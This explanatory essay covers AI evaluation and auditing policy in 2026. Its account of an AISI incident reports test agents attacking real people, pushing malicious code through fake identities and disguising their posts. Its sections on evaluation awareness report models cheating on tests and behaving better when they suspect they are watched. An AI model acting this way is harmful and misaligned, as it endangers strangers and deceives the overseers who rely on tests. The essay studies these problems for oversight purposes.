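On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", but it also gave the government a larger part in testing. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They would also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

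The order also required agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to require a licence.

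Officials showed the framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that it exempts open models, which anyone can download. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September.

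A company may find it hard to refuse this voluntary review. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service Yicai, reports that in mid-June of that year the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies had no real room to refuse once the White House saw a security risk.

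On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued that the government could use it to keep a model from the public, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. They also argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own law.

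Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The letter accepted that officials might withhold some parts. But publishing who makes the decision, how long it takes and how a company can object would not help anyone cheat. Jess Ritchie had a similar grievance about the tests of his battery additive.

### The institute whose test agents attacked strangers

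In late July 2026 AISI made a serious mistake of its own. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking problem on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' filters to test the limits of what the models could do.

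In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included such actions. That is a high rate, although most of the actions were part of one sustained effort.

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to strangers and left messages offering to work with other agents on the same problem. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

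The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. But it admitted that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented the worst outcome.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked or had told them what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the problem appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the correct instructions.

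AISI wrote that it existed to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour in a controlled evaluation, but this evaluation was not under control. It also had some warning, because a week before the alert it had published a finding that models cheated in all its tests of hacking ability. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved.

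AISI handled the aftermath better. It notified GitHub, the website where the agents had posted their code, and published its account in early August, about a week after the alert. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators had wondered whether earlier incidents at AI companies were stunts to show off powerful products. AISI had to justify its budget, but it had no product to sell, so its account was harder to dismiss.

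AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and changed how it designed them, and it resumed most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month it published a further study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It had also said it intended to have METR review the incident. An outside review would be valuable because almost everything the public knows about AISI's mistake comes from AISI.

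### The accord and the new demand for auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of protection: a company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it too, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board.

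Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with officials. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January. They set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies will write the standards themselves, and they may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, which is odd because an audit needs criteria.

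Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, who reports to the board committee that is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right. Without those definitions, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or ask for an audit so narrow that it misses the main risks.

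The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law signed in July as the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. Developers can still be tempted to look for a lenient auditor when audits are compulsory, as Gujarat's pollution audits showed.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). It can also appoint independent experts to do this, so the developer does not choose the examiner. The results go to the Commission, which can restrict a model's sale in Europe or fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

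European rules are vaguer about evaluators whom companies invite in. Under a code of practice that accompanies the law, developers should give these evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define "appropriate".

### The accounting board as a model

If companies hire auditors, somebody has to check whether the auditors are any good. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed that governments create an "auditor of auditors". Its main model was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts.

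Congress created that board after two accounting scandals. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts. The year before the collapse, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from consulting and other work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the investigation advanced. In July 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, went bankrupt after recording billions of dollars of running costs as investments.

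Before 2002, the big accounting firms largely reviewed one another. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law nine days after WorldCom's bankruptcy, gave that job to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its standards. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Public companies fund the board through a compulsory fee. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors.

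A similar board for AI would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest the board could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. To make the board harder to capture, they propose funding it from several sources, letting more than one government appoint and remove its members, and reserving many seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

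The proposal also includes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. At the first, which matches the best current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, the auditor has more access to private information and looks at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to audit a company at the top two levels.

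The company's directors, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary was fair. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a company can alter its models within days of an audit.

Auditors would also need some protection. A small firm that criticised a large company in good faith could face a ruinous lawsuit, so it might avoid auditing the riskiest models, where an audit would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues propose shielding auditors who follow good practice, but they warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

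Many of the people who wrote the proposal worked for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, the commercial successor to Underwriters Laboratories. Not all of them endorsed every part. Their interest is a reason to scrutinise the claim that AI companies need many more audits, but a board with power over auditors would also make those organisations' work harder.

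### Would the board be enough?

The accounting board has not made auditors independent of the companies they audit, which still pay them. Some of the board's staff also left for the accounting firm KPMG and helped it learn in advance which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case that included this misconduct. A board for AI would probably recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and the developers, so it would face the same risk of leaks.

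Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also draws on Enron but proposes that AI companies pay for independent assessments through a common fund. Like the central fund in Gujarat, this would end direct payment from a company to its examiner. But it would do much less than Gujarat's reform if each company could still choose its examiner.

A more basic difficulty is that AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors had long before 2002, and AEF-1 does not supply one. An inspector can check whether a financial auditor followed those rules. Brundage and colleagues recognise that fixed rules could turn AI audits into box-ticking, while loose ones would let companies look for an auditor who will give the opinion they want. They would keep the goals constant and change the methods as AI develops, which is sensible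 but leaves the board to decide what the goals require.

Auditors have little practice to build on. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 publications about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The searches were run in November 2024, so the review misses recent work inside AI companies, but very little of that work had produced published results.

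The Center for Democracy and Technology worries that audits could overlook the harms that affect people most. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, so an employer can decide that its tool does not count.

An audit of this kind can still help an AI developer in court, where a clean report, like a UL label, could serve as evidence that it had been careful. If the auditor had examined only a small part of the system, the report would protect the developer against claims from people harmed by the rest of it. This is a strong argument against accepting an audit just because the company calls it independent. It is a weaker argument against audits in general, because a developer without one can still tell a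 court that its own tests found nothing wrong.

### The four questions

AISI and CAISI choose what to test, but a company can decline to give them early access. In the United States, a secret score now determines which models qualify for the federal review.

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither needs fees from developers. But ministers and members of Congress can cut the institutes' budgets or change their duties, and both governments changed those duties in 2025.

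Anyone can use AISI's free software to run similar tests on a released model. Few people could repeat AISI's most important tests, because they require access to an unreleased model or one with its filters turned off. Outsiders cannot check a decision under the American framework without knowing the rules.

AISI publicly disclosed its mistake within about a week and stopped the dangerous tests, although it investigated itself and decided when to resume them. The accord leaves each company's directors to deal with a bad audit. Only the European Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model's sale in response to one of its own evaluations.

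## AI safety tests that a model can recognise

An honest, well-funded evaluator who is free to publish can still mislead people, because a model may behave differently in tests and in use. Fire tests on foam plastics gave misleading results because foam heats differently in a test tunnel and in a room. An AI test can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

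An evaluator cannot tell from a good score alone whether a model is safe or behaves safely only in tests. If the evaluator passes a model that later harms people, the public cannot easily see whether the model fooled the evaluator or the company influenced the evaluator. Either way, people would have reason to doubt the evaluator's next report.

### How often models suspect a test

In 2025 researchers from Apollo Research and the training programme MATS used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to examine whether models could tell tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the leading models did this nearly as well as people, but overestimated the likelihood that a transcript came from a test. That October, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had objected during a clumsy test of political flattery: "I'd prefer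 if we were just honest about what's happening."

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to near American levels. Neo Research, the Singapore laboratory that measured this, gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

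Britain's institute reported a much higher figure in December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI also warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

In that test, the model nearly always considered the possibility that it was being tested. This does not show that the model could tell a test from real use, because a model that suspected a test in every ordinary conversation would score just as high. It also does not show that the model behaved differently as a result.

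A low figure would not be reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent.

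### Does suspicion change behaviour?

To learn whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models secretly misbehaved more when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. Anthropic tried something similar with Opus 4.6 by suppressing an internal signal linked to recognising tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's finding that misaligned behaviour then rose moderately but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's level. Random changes to the model's internal workings had much smaller effects, so the increase probably did not come from tampering alone. This is good evidence that a test can make a model look safer than it is.

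OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction when it studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its performance shifted substantially in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was true or false. Models may therefore sometimes fail because they guess wrongly what the tester wants. The result is convenient for OpenAI, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without its records of real use.

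A small experiment in November 2026 suggests that the effect also varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. But if the effect differs this much between versions, an evaluator cannot correct for it by adding the same allowance to every score.

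Developers do not always measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the company's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal activity. A judge model classified 43 per cent of transcripts as cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

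After the July incident in which AISI's test agents attacked real people, AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. This is sensible, since a model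 that wrongly decides people are not real could make the same mistake outside a test.

### The same task from different people

A model may also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this in *User awareness in frontier models*, which Transluce published in August 2026. They gave Claude 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Each identity consisted of an email address and a short note about the person's background.

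Each identity was paired with the same hundred or so items in each of four tasks. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard question, grade an answer, and respond to a request that might be harmful.

When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, was 1.5 points less confident of solving the hard questions, and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect was larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, its confidence in its own predictions fell by 5 points. Invented people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer seems to explain only part of the effect.

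The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Twenty-two of the models were less confident of their own behaviour with Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6, for example, did so in 64 per cent of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent, though Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63 per cent.

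This study kept the tasks the same, so it can show that the apparent user caused the change, whereas AISI's 96 per cent only measures how often a model raised a suspicion. But the average effects were small, and two of the four tasks asked Claude to predict its performance instead of measuring it. Recognising a researcher is also different from recognising a test. The finding still matters for evaluators because many tests use invented people and companies, and could miss how a model treats real ones.

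### One model, several scores

A model's score also depends on the tools, instructions, time and number of attempts that the evaluator gives it through software called a harness. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in AISI's hacking tests, allowing ten times as much computation improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so even the best score did not show the limit of what the model could do.

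Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task in a test, and its attempts are independent. If an evaluator counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the score more than triples:

*one attempt: 20 per cent*

*best of five: 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent*

Another model that always solved the same fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest would score 20 per cent under both rules. If two companies published scores under different rules, readers could mistake the difference in counting for a difference in ability.

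The better rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs a right answer straight away cares most about the first attempt. The best of several matters more when someone can easily try again and see whether an attempt worked, as a hacker often can. Repeated attempts also make safeguards look weaker. A model that refuses a dangerous request 95 per cent of the time would comply at least once in ten tries about 40 per cent of the time, if the attempts were independent.

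The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of model does. AISI tested whether 17 text models and 6 speech models would disclose that they were AI. Wording explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. A test built on a few similar questions could therefore produce a ranking of models that does not hold for real users.

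Models can also get credit for work they did not do. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Reviewers can miss such cases, and AISI describes the amount of cheating it detected in its own tests as a minimum.

### Results that go out of date

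UL's inspectors could check that the extinguishers leaving a factory matched the sample that had passed. An AI company's next model is supposed to differ from the last, so evaluators may learn little about it from an old result. Four days before the experiment on Fable 5.2, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are being tested.

More formal work takes longer. On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed a report from August. About three weeks after the review came out, people were already testing Fable 5.2. Older results would be more useful if behaviour changed predictably from one model to the next, but Zhong and colleagues found that newer versions did not consistently react more or less to the user's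 identity.

### Remedies and objections

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. In its study of whether models admit to being AI, AISI used human-written questions because they were far more varied than machine-written ones. But a model that has learned to look for tests may find new clues, and a test with real internet access can harm strangers, as AISI discovered in July. Realistic tests may also make models more likely to mistake a real situation for a simulated one.

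Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators should sample a model's behaviour "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Sampling also requires users' private data, which the company controls. It is probably most useful for checking whether a model behaves in use as it did in earlier tests, and it cannot replace tests before release.

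Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Written reasoning can still help show whether a model suspects a test. Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. Without the reasoning, readers would have seen only the reassuring result. But newer models often reveal less in their reasoning, and measurements of internal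 activity are hard to interpret, as the dispute over Anthropic's 43 per cent figure shows. Outsiders also need the company's permission to take these measurements, which is one reason evaluators seek embedded access.

Fixed protocols would make scores easier to compare. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for the models it compares. When it changed its tasks and software, it announced this and tested models again. But a standard harness can understate what a model can do. GPT-5.5, for example, did better at long hacking tasks with a harness that preserved important information as the work went on. An evaluator could publish both a standard score and the best score it can obtain, but this costs more. Tasks that stay in use for years may also end up in a model's training data.

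Finally, evaluators can state what they did not test. METR disclosed that its October review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. It also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but redacted nothing. AISI listed evaluation awareness and the small number of scenarios as limits of its sabotage tests on Claude models. OpenAI recommends that reports also describe the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and how evaluators checked for cheating.

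Such statements help an expert decide how much weight to give a result, but they can easily be left out of a headline or an advertisement. They also cannot turn a test that a model recognised into evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested.

### The four questions

AISI and Transluce chose their own tests, and OpenAI's researchers studied how the company's own agents behaved. No outside body decided which harness a published score should use or how many attempts it should allow.

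Taxpayers paid for AISI's work, and OpenAI paid for its own. Cost limited what researchers could learn, because every extra model, attempt or wording adds to the computing bill. peralice tested only one change to the instructions because the experiments were expensive.

Zhong and colleagues published their transcripts, and others could repeat most of their study on models that anyone can pay to use. Outsiders would need the companies' help to repeat AISI's test of a pre-release model or OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use.

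METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half after reviewers found cheating, and both figures are public. Evaluators cannot make a similar correction when a model scores well because it recognised the test, since they may never find out.
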